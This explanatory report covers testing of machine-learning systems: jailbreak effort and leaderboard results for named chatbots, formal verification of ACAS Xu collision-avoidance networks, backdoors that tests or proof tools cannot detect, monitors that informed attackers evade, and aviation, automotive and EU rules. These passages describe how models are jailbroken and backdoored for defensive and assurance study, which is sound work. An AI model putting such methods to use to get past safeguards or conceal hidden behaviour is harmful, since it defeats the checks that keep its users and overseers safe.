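If every defence eventually fails, it may be more useful to measure how much work it takes to break one. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known method, but more than seven hours to develop a new method for the second. The attacks succeeded at similar rates, 98% and 89%, so an ordinary test would have shown little progress.

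*TRACE* (2026) gives a simple formula for effort:

cost per success = average cost per attempt / success rate

Suppose an attempt costs $2. If 40% of attempts work on an undefended model, each success costs $5 on average. If a defence lowers the rate to 1%, each success costs $200, or 40 times as much. When no attempt succeeds, testers can't calculate the cost per success, but they can still estimate a minimum. After 1,000 independent failures, the rule of three puts the success rate below 0.3%, so a success would cost at least about $667.

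*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) applied a more detailed version of this idea to four models in July 2026. The researchers, who work with the nonprofit FAR.AI, combined 67 known techniques at random into 1,000 attacks. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They then tried 500 combinations guided by experts.

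| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and is a minimum, like the $667 above. The differences between companies matter because an attacker who fails with one model can try another. But the dollar figures are based on random search, and expertise changes them a great deal. Only 6.3% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the guided ones.

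Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the result isn't unique to one release. However, they deliberately left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, including the technique AISI had announced in February. Attacks of this kind defeated the twelve defences in 2025. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, had already reported a break of Fable 5 in June. The July result is good evidence that the model resists common methods, but little evidence of how it would fare against a determined specialist.

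Newer models still fail occasionally. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. Fifty independent attempts would succeed at least once about 51% of the time against Astra and 95% against Neon, but real attempts aren't independent, and a company may block the account long before the fiftieth.

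Researchers disagree about whether the effort needed to break a defence should count. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues make a similar argument about a defence that falls after a day on a cluster of graphics chips, whereas a good cipher is supposed to take centuries to break. They are right about whether a defence works in principle. But if a company runs a model on its own computers, seven hours of suspicious requests give it a chance to notice the attacker and then fix the weakness. The benefit is smaller if the attacker shares the method, because only the first attacker has to pay for the search and others can copy the result.

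The effort an attack takes also doesn't measure the harm it does. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a scale for grading jailbreaks that considers what the attacker gains and how widely the method works, as well as how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Other researchers have refined the measurement of effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives less weight to successes that took more steps, and *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures how soon the first success comes within a fixed budget.

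### Attackers with less access

The image defences failed against attackers who had the network's parameters, which most real attackers don't. These failures refute the papers' claims of protection against attackers with full access. But *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that a defence broken in this way might still stop a weaker attacker, and that few researchers had checked.

Attackers with less access sometimes fail. Pictures made to fool one network typically fool another less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues, and most signs designed using public networks failed to fool commercial cars. An attacker who can repeatedly query the target has a much better chance. Even if the target returns only its final label, an attack that runs for long enough can do as well as one that uses the gradient.

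Keeping the design secret helped only a little in the one language-model case where Nasr and colleagues measured it. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it. The contest participants also had limited information and still succeeded in every scenario.

For a car or a face lock, limited access may be part of the protection, especially if the maker limits the number of attempts. Anyone with an account can query a public chatbot, so its developers should assume that attackers will at least be patient and learn from each reply. Attackers normally have full access to models whose parameters anyone can download. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any separate filter, and the developer can't repair the downloaded copies afterwards.

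## Proof instead of testing: an aircraft collision-avoidance network

When Athalye and colleagues attacked image defences in 2018, they left out two because they had mathematical proofs. A proof covers every input in a stated region, so no attack within that region can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. Since 2017, researchers have often tried their proof methods on a set of small networks that generate collision-avoidance advice for aircraft.

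### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that tells the remote pilot or autopilot whether to turn and in which direction. As Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Reluplex* (2017), its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for the computers on an aircraft. They then trained 45 neural networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Researchers study an early prototype of these networks.

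Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft and a nearby "intruder":

- ρ, the distance between them in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading compared with the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, which has nine. The network returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

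Engineers had checked earlier collision-avoidance systems with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for a network, which also gives an answer for every combination of inputs between the simulated ones. They therefore wrote down ten properties and tried to prove them. Property 3 is that if an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". In symbols, with s for the score, if

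1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960

then

s(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores

The angles are in radians, so the intruder is within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and within 2.4 degrees of flying in the opposite direction. Property 7 covers every direction, distances up to 60,760 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. Property 3 covers about one forty-millionth of that range, so if testers drew 1.5 million inputs evenly from the whole range, probably none would fall in property 3's region.

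### Carrying a range of inputs through a neuron

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, a and b, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = max(0, 3a − 2b + 1)

The sum inside the brackets is smallest when a = 0 and b = 1, which gives −1, and largest when a = 1 and b = 0, which gives 4. The output therefore lies between 0 and 4 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

Now suppose the neuron's output must never exceed 3.9. The inputs that break this rule occupy one corner of the square of possible inputs, about 1/1,200 of its area. A tester who tried 1,000 random inputs would have a 43% chance of missing them all. The interval calculation shows immediately that the rule might fail, and the corner a = 1, b = 0 confirms that it does.

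A program can pass the intervals through a whole network layer by layer, but they tend to become too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy an input x between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but the program tracks only the range of each copy, so it calculates a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x in half and checking each half separately narrows the result to between −0.5 and 0.5. The best current tools combine splitting with bounds that keep track of how neurons depend on each other.

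### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues' program, also called Reluplex, searches for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. Showing that none exists proves the property. Each neuron in these networks is either off and outputs 0, or on and passes its sum through unchanged. Once a program has fixed the state of every neuron, the network is linear, and a standard method called simplex can find a counterexample or rule one out.

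However, 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations of states, or about 10^90. Reluplex avoids trying most of them by letting neurons temporarily break the on/off rule while it searches, then repairing them. It considers the two states separately only for a neuron that it has had to repair five times. Often, setting the states of about 10% of the neurons this way determined the rest.

| Property | Networks checked | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved | Hours |
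|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2 | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

In total, Reluplex settled 166 of 171 problems in about ten days of computing. It proved 130 and refuted 36.

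Most of the refutations did not reveal a fault. Property 2 is that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues later decided that breaking this rule was acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. Property 8 is that after a "weak left", if the separation in height is large, the network either repeats that advice or gives "clear of conflict". On the counterexample, the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Ordinary testing in simulation had already found the same disagreement.

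Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could alter the advice. Checking takes much longer when the allowed changes are larger. For one input, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to show that changes of up to 0.01 in each value could not alter the advice, but four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

### The size of network that tools can handle now

Proof tools have become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between 13 of them. The ACAS Xu part had 186 problems, including properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three tools solved all 186, including those Reluplex had failed to solve, and found that the property held in 139 and failed in 47.

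The table gives some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ImageNet classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

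The percentages solved aren't comparable across sets, because the designers of some sets removed the easy problems. But the number of parameters is clearly a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers are tiny, but they multiply and rescale values in ways that are harder to bound than the operations of simple on/off neurons. The ImageNet classifier has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but some of its problems allow a change to only a single pixel. All of these networks are far smaller than a modern chatbot.

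Proofs are also easier for networks trained to be provable, but such networks are less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen supplied some of the best image classifiers of this kind for the contest. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 of 255 steps per colour value, his best network was provably right on 35.5% of test pictures. Without any attack, it got 57.2% right, compared with 93.6% for the most robust model on the RobustBench scoreboard. A stronger attack could still lower that model's 75.28% accuracy under attack, but not the 35.5%, provided the proofs are correct.

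The tools can contain bugs. Eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Some errors may also go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported all 200 transformer properties as true, 77 more than the winner could prove. The set's designers had removed most of the pictures with known counterexamples, and warned that the set might not expose a tool that wrongly declares properties true. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect answers, although a team at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

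### Estimating how rare a failure is

If a network is too large for a proof, testers can estimate the probability of failure instead. Webb and colleagues did this with the search that found all 172 faulty properties of a small car-collision network. Each round keeps only the tenth of the inputs that come closest to failing, and multiplying these shares together gives the estimate:

probability of failure = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K

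where P₁ is the share of inputs that pass the first threshold, P₂ is the share of those that pass the second, and so on through all K rounds. If the search reaches failures after 12 rounds with a share of 0.1 each, the estimate is 0.1^12, or one in a trillion. With the settings Webb and colleagues used, that takes about 120 million runs of the network. Purely random testing would need about a trillion runs to expect even one failure.

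The method doesn't depend on how the network works inside, so it can handle larger networks. Webb and colleagues applied it to an image classifier with about two million parameters, and each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes. The method is also useful when a property is false. A proof tool can show only that a counterexample exists, but a car maker may need to know whether it would occur every day or once in a million years.

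That number is irrelevant to an attacker, because it is calculated for inputs that arrive by chance. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues treated any probability below about 10^−109 as zero. At that rate, a network could still misclassify 10^2822 of the 10^2931 nearly identical versions of a CIFAR-10 picture, and an attacker needs only one. Computing the estimate may also help an attacker, because the search produces failing inputs as a by-product.

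### What a proved property leaves out

A proof's usefulness depends on the property it establishes, and Property 3 is narrow. It rules out "clear of conflict" but allows any turn, even one towards the intruder. It also applies only when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. The proof doesn't cover an intruder 1,900 feet away, or one approaching from 10 degrees to the side. Other properties cover some of those cases, but nobody has shown that the ten together guarantee safe behaviour. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an analysis of whether aircraft that follow the advice would avoid each other.

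Whether a property holds can depend on which networks are checked. Katz and colleagues did not check property 3 on three networks, which the system uses when its previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay separated in height for another 60, 80 or 100 seconds. The 2026 contest included these networks and, going by the order of its published results, the property is false for all three. The advice that violates the property may be sensible when the aircraft are at different heights, but anyone who had heard only that researchers had proved the property would wrongly think it held for these networks too.

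Checking new properties can also reveal new failures in a network that researchers have studied for years. The 2026 contest added 50 "monotonic" properties for the ACAS Xu networks, and four tools refuted every one. The name suggests that a score should move in only one direction as an input rises. Ladner and colleagues don't describe these properties, so it isn't clear whether the failures matter for safety.

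For image classifiers, proofs usually show that no change below a certain size alters the label. Such a proof doesn't cover larger changes, rotations or stickers. Making a network more robust to changes within the size limit can also make it less robust to changes outside it. Webb and colleagues followed a digit classifier as it was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its robustness to changes of 0.2 improved, but its robustness to changes of 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds of training.

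A spoofing attack may not need to violate any proven property. The ACAS Xu proofs cover how a network responds to its five inputs, not whether those inputs are accurate. If a false signal makes a nearby intruder seem ten miles away, even a fully verified network will output "clear of conflict", which is the correct response to those inputs.

### The model in the proof and the program on the aircraft

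Proofs usually treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common "double precision" format, calculating 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right can give 0, because the format can't represent 2^53 + 1 exactly, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. A network adds thousands of terms, and the order of addition can depend on the chip, the software and how the computer divides the work. On some systems, the order varies between runs.

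Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a tool can correctly bound a network's exact output without bounding the output of the program that people run. Doing the proof in exact arithmetic doesn't solve this, because the program still rounds its calculations.

They also showed that someone who supplies a network could exploit the difference. They built networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as its precision or the order in which it adds numbers. On most computers, such a network behaves much as the proof predicts. On the targeted kind of computer, it can behave completely differently, for example by swapping its two answers on most inputs. The attack needs no special input because the computer itself triggers it. The networks misled every proof tool that Szász and colleagues tested.

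This attack requires control over the network's parameters and some knowledge of the customer's equipment, so it mainly concerns people who use networks from suppliers they don't trust. In an honestly built network, the more likely problem is an input so close to a boundary that rounding changes the answer. Szász and colleagues know of no tool that gives a valid guarantee when the order of operations varies unpredictably. They mention a possible workaround, fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit. Customers can also expose this kind of swap by testing a network on the equipment they will use.

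Rounding can also affect the proof tool. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that its answers were therefore not fully guaranteed. One of them appears to have been wrong. Reluplex found property 2 false for 35 of 36 networks, but in the 2026 results it was false for 34, and several tools independently proved it for the other two. The contest now checks every counterexample on the same version of standard software, which makes the verdicts repeatable, though Ladner and colleagues note that borderline cases could still come out differently elsewhere.

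### Backdoors that tests cannot find

The networks that Szász and colleagues built contain a kind of backdoor, hidden behaviour that the supplier can trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that it can be impossible for a customer to find a backdoor by testing, however thorough the testing is.

Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor and keep a secret key. With the key, it could calculate a tiny change to any application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. It could then sell this service to applicants.

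Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a supplier can add such a backdoor to any classifier. Without the key, no efficient test that only sends inputs and reads the answers can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, so the two get practically the same test scores. A test is efficient if its running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications cannot produce another without the key.

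The result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning that nobody can forge a signature in a reasonable time without the secret key. Much of the internet's security depends on the same assumption. The guarantee doesn't cover a customer who can examine the parameters, because they might notice something odd.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved, however, that a backdoor in two simple kinds of network can stay hidden even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. The proof needs stronger assumptions. For one kind of network, it assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For the other, it assumes that a faint pattern planted in random data is hard to detect, a problem known as sparse PCA. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, and the second result doesn't cover the large networks in common use.

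Goldwasser and colleagues consider undetectable backdoors a major obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose a method trains perfectly robust networks, and a supplier can make backdoored versions that no efficient program can distinguish from them. A formal verification tool that is never wrong cannot certify a backdoored network as robust, because tiny changes to its input do alter its answers. If the tool is also efficient, it cannot tell the two kinds of network apart, so it cannot certify the robust ones either.

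A buyer who can only test a network can measure its accuracy on ordinary inputs and may catch careless mistakes. But no number of passed tests can rule out a deliberate backdoor, so the decision to use the network has to depend partly on who trained it. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier must assume it could contain a backdoor.

They also looked at ways to limit the damage without detecting the backdoor. The signature-based kind can survive a little extra training by the buyer. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large the triggering changes are, and a supplier who knows about the noise can plan for it. The buyer could also require proof that the supplier ran an agreed training program correctly, using random numbers that the supplier didn't choose. That works if the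 supplier provides only computing power, but it is much harder to arrange if the buyer is also paying for the supplier's expertise in designing the training.

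## How safety standards and laws use test results

Somebody has to decide whether a network's test results are good enough for it to advise a pilot or read road signs. In safety-critical industries, developers often support that decision with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Standards and laws affect what goes into the case, including whether the developer has to consider attackers.

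### Where test results enter an assurance case

Suppose a car maker wants to show that its software reads stop signs well enough for city driving. A very simple case might make these claims:

- On signs like those in the test, the software misses fewer than 1 in 10,000. The evidence is a test on 30,000 independently chosen signs without a miss, from which the rule of three gives this limit.
- Signs in the city resemble those in the test. The evidence is a record of where, when and in what weather the team collected the test signs.
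- When the software misses a sign, the driver nearly always stops anyway. The evidence is a trial with ordinary drivers.

If 1,000 of these cars pass a particular sign every day, the software should miss it at most about once every ten days. If someone then adds stickers that fool half of the cars, the software will miss that sign 500 times a day. The limit of 1 in 10,000 is still correct for signs like those in the test, but the attacker has changed the city's signs so that they no longer all resemble those.

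To cover attacks, the developer has to add a claim about them, with a threat model and separate evidence, such as a proof or the results of adaptive attacks. Attack results go out of date sooner than a count of ordinary errors, because somebody may invent a better attack at any time.

Even without an attacker, it is hard to show that the inputs a network receives in use resemble those it was tested on. In *Assured Autonomy*, Kuhn describes two collections of satellite images for training networks to detect aircraft, with 21,151 images of Southern California and 10,849 of Northern California. Researchers described each image by 12 features, each with three ranges, which gives 594 ways to pair a range of one feature with a range of another. Of the pairs found in the northern images, 12% never occurred in the southern ones, while only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern images.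 A network trained on the southern images did worse on the northern ones, but training on the northern images caused no such drop on the southern ones, even though the northern collection was smaller.

One pair of collections isn't enough to establish a general rule, but a comparison like this is better evidence of resemblance than the number of images is. It would not reveal an attacker's stickers unless someone had included stickers among the features.

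### Aircraft software

The main standard for software on civil aircraft, DO-178C, bases the amount of testing it requires on the worst effect a failure could have. Developers write tests from the software's requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

The strictest level uses modified condition/decision coverage, or MCDC, the aviation criterion that Sun and colleagues adapted for neural networks. Three tests can show that each condition matters by itself in a warning that sounds when an aircraft is both low and descending fast. One test makes both conditions true, and the other two each make a different condition false. Large programs have a huge number of these decisions, and testing to this level typically takes 85–90% or more of the software budget, according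 to NIST's *Autonomous Systems*.

Neural networks have hardly any of the logical decisions that MCDC measures, so NIST considers MCDC difficult or impossible to apply to them. DO-178C also doesn't require evidence that software can withstand deliberate attack, which aviation authorities cover in separate security rules.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed both gaps in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024. For now, the agency will accept machine learning only where a failure would have limited consequences.

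| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code coverage in DO-178C | Machine learning under Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | MCDC | Not accepted |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision outcome | Not accepted |
| C | Major | Every statement | Possible |
| D | Minor | None | Possible |

For the permitted levels, the developer must define the range of conditions in which the network has to work (its operational design domain) and show that the data represent those conditions. The developer must also estimate how often the network will fail on new inputs. EASA points out that such error rates are averages, which developers should take into account.

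Under Issue 02, developers should identify the security risks that machine learning introduces, document their defences, and verify that the defences work through a combination of analysis, security testing and review. The suggested list of risks includes evasion, poisoned training data, and "oracle" attacks, in which someone sends a series of inputs to learn how the model behaves.

Developers choose their own defences, largely because nobody has a reliable one to prescribe. EASA says that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases, and it expects protection to become less effective sooner than it does for ordinary aviation technology. It also describes evasion as small changes to an input that greatly change the output. A developer who tested only such small changes would miss a false signal that places a nearby aircraft ten miles away.

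These rules are still being developed. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026) lists detailed specifications the agency proposed in November 2025 and a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance from June 2026. Issue 03 extends the guidance to systems that operate with little or no human involvement, and EASA (2026) took comments on it until August 12. EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases the work on Issue 02. The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE are also writing a process standard, ED-324, which was open for consultation in 2025, according to *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026).

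### Road vehicles

A car's camera and software can both work as designed and still fail to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards like this, which arise even though nothing has broken. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers change the design to make known hazardous scenarios safer, and look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

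ISO 21448's search for unknown hazards resembles the search for untested regions, but the standard excludes cybersecurity threats. It therefore covers a striped fence that confuses a stereo camera, but not the same stripes projected by an attacker. Car makers handle deliberate attacks under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. This division is reasonable, but the safety and security teams could both overlook a projected pattern because the attacker doesn't break into any electronics. The fix may also be the same for the fence and the projector. For example, Bhupathiraju and colleagues' software fix for stereo cameras targets the false match, regardless of its cause.

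ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts car safety engineering to AI. It centers on an assurance case, in which the developer has to argue, with evidence, that the AI meets its safety requirements. The evidence can cover the data, the design, the tests and the measures taken once the cars are on the road. The standard sets no universal pass mark, so the developer has to choose and justify the metrics and thresholds. It mainly addresses faults and inadequate performance, so a convincing assurance case could still contain little about attackers.

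### General guidance on testing AI

*Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems*, from ISO (2020), names six coverage measures for neural networks: neuron, threshold, sign change, value change, sign-sign and layer coverage. It also includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to create adversarial examples to find defects. However, it defines an adversarial example as a small change to an input that the model handles correctly, which excludes a mask held up to a face lock. The document is a technical report, so it sets no requirements for developers.

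A newer ISO document, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), does contain requirements for organisations that choose to follow it. Developers list the risks, rate each by likelihood and severity, and choose tests to match. The options include specialist coverage measures for AI, such as neuron coverage, but developers don't have to calculate neuron coverage if they see no risk that calls for it.

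Evidence that a system can withstand attack therefore depends on the developer's list of risks. Suggested grounds for rating a risk's likelihood include the quality of the requirements, the skills of the staff, the complexity of the system, and past experience. These grounds suit accidental faults better than attacks, because there is no past experience of an attack that nobody has tried. The same series has a separate part on red teaming, in which testers take the role of attackers. The standard for biometric testing has its own error rates for each type of forgery.

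### Official advice about attacks

The terminology guide that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST in 2025 covers only deliberate attacks. It is voluntary and no test result can satisfy it, but a developer can use its categories to write a threat model and to look for types of attack missing from a test plan. It identifies three defences against evasion that have held up relatively well: adversarial training, formal verification, and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. All three reduce accuracy or require more computing power. The organisation using the model has to decide which to adopt and how much risk to accept.

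In March 2020, CERT/CC, a US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, treated the weakness as a single vulnerability in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks. Its warnings usually list the affected products and the update that fixes them, but this one lists no vendor because the problem isn't specific to any product. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, testing with known attacks, and ordinary layers of protection around the model, but warned that adversarial training offers no guarantee. An attack could take anywhere from seconds to weeks of computing on ordinary hardware.

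Treating the weakness as a class was sensible, because replacing one network with another trained in the same way wouldn't remove it. But it is too sweeping to claim, as the note does, that an attacker who can interact with such a model can always fool it. For some networks, researchers have proved that no change below a certain size alters the answer on particular inputs. How much access an attacker has also matters a great deal in practice, as the failed attacks on commercial cars' sign recognition showed.

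### The European Union's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act will require systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, developers will have to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples and poisoned training data.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) postponed these duties in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

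| AI system | When Article 15 applies |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as identifying people remotely by their faces | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Safety components of aircraft, cars and machinery | Not directly, but through each industry's own rules |

Systems already on the market by these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Aviation rules on AI safety components must take Article 15 into account, and EASA proposed specifications in 2025 in response to this part of the Act. The list of high-risk biometric uses leaves out systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, so it doesn't cover an ordinary face lock or a bank's voice check.

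Article 15 doesn't state how many attacks a system must withstand, or of what kind. Standards are supposed to fill in the details, and a developer who follows an officially recognised one can presume that the system complies. The draft standard on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026. It covers the same types of attack as the Act and is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a defence is adequate. Until a final version exists, developers have to decide what level of cybersecurity is "appropriate". For most of the listed uses other than biometrics, they will also assess their own compliance. They could then repeat the mistake behind many failed defences, which had passed only tests run by their own creators.

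### Limits on where a system may operate

If tests can't show that a network is safe everywhere, its maker can restrict it to conditions like those in the tests. The product has to enforce that restriction, because stating it in the manual isn't enough. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NIST describes the cause as a very rare combination of a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had let the driver use Autopilot on a road Tesla hadn't designed it for, and in 2017 it recommended that car makers build in limits to prevent this. In 2019, another Tesla driver died in Florida when the car, on Autopilot, hit a crossing truck. The board again criticised Tesla for not limiting where the system could operate.

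These crashes were accidents, and an enforced limit might have prevented them. Limits are less useful against an attacker, who can put stickers on a sign inside the permitted area, but they can still reduce the harm. For example, because EASA does not accept machine learning at levels A and B, a successful attack on a network should not be able to cause a catastrophe by itself.

### Independent sensors

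A second sensor helps most when it fails at different times from the first. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. If the scanner instead misses a tenth of the obstacles that the camera misses, both miss the same obstacle one time in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. EASA therefore tells developers who duplicate a function to check that the errors are uncorrelated.

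A test of whether a backup network fails on the same inputs as the main network has to include attacks. In a 2013 experiment on digit recognition, images altered to fool one network often fooled another, while random noise of the same size rarely did. Testing with noise alone would have made the second network look like a much better backup than it was.

Two components can also share a weakness because they use the same signal. For example, running a neural network and a classical algorithm on the same stereo pictures would add little protection against repeating patterns, which can fool both.

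A laser scanner measures distance differently from a camera, so a striped pattern shouldn't fool both, but attackers can fool scanners too, even on a moving car. Fooling both sensors would take two attacks at once, which is harder but not obviously impossible. The car also needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. If it brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by fooling one of them, and if it brakes only when both do, fooling one is enough to hide an obstacle.

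### Monitoring in use

EASA wants systems to check during operation that their inputs are within the declared domain, and to respond safely when they aren't. It considers this check relatively simple when the inputs are a few numbers and much harder when they are images. But even with a few numbers, a monitor that rejects impossible values will still accept a false distance within the normal range.

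Monitors that check images have done badly against attackers who know about them. For example, the detector that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested caught none of the pictures designed to get past it. Monitoring works better when an attack takes many attempts on the company's own computers, where the company may notice them. A car maker does not see these attempts if the attacker practises on a car at home.

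Monitoring also includes checking that a product still performs as it did at release. ISO calls it essential to repeat the original model tests periodically. Repeating them will reveal a faulty update, or deterioration in a system that keeps learning. But an unchanged network will normally produce the same outputs from the same inputs, even if the conditions in which it is used have changed. Testers need new inputs from actual use to find out whether the tests still represent that use.

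### Retesting after incidents

An incident gives developers an input that their tests missed, if the system recorded it. EASA wants aircraft systems to record enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during a deviation and, as far as possible, before it. Engineers can then reproduce the failure, fix the system and add the input to their tests.

The results depend on how widely developers search for new attacks after a fix. Anthropic paid people to attack both its original conversation filters and their replacements, and the replacements seem to have failed about half as often. Extra training for the Go program KataGo stopped the original adversary but not a retrained one, and replaying the old games could not have revealed the new attack.
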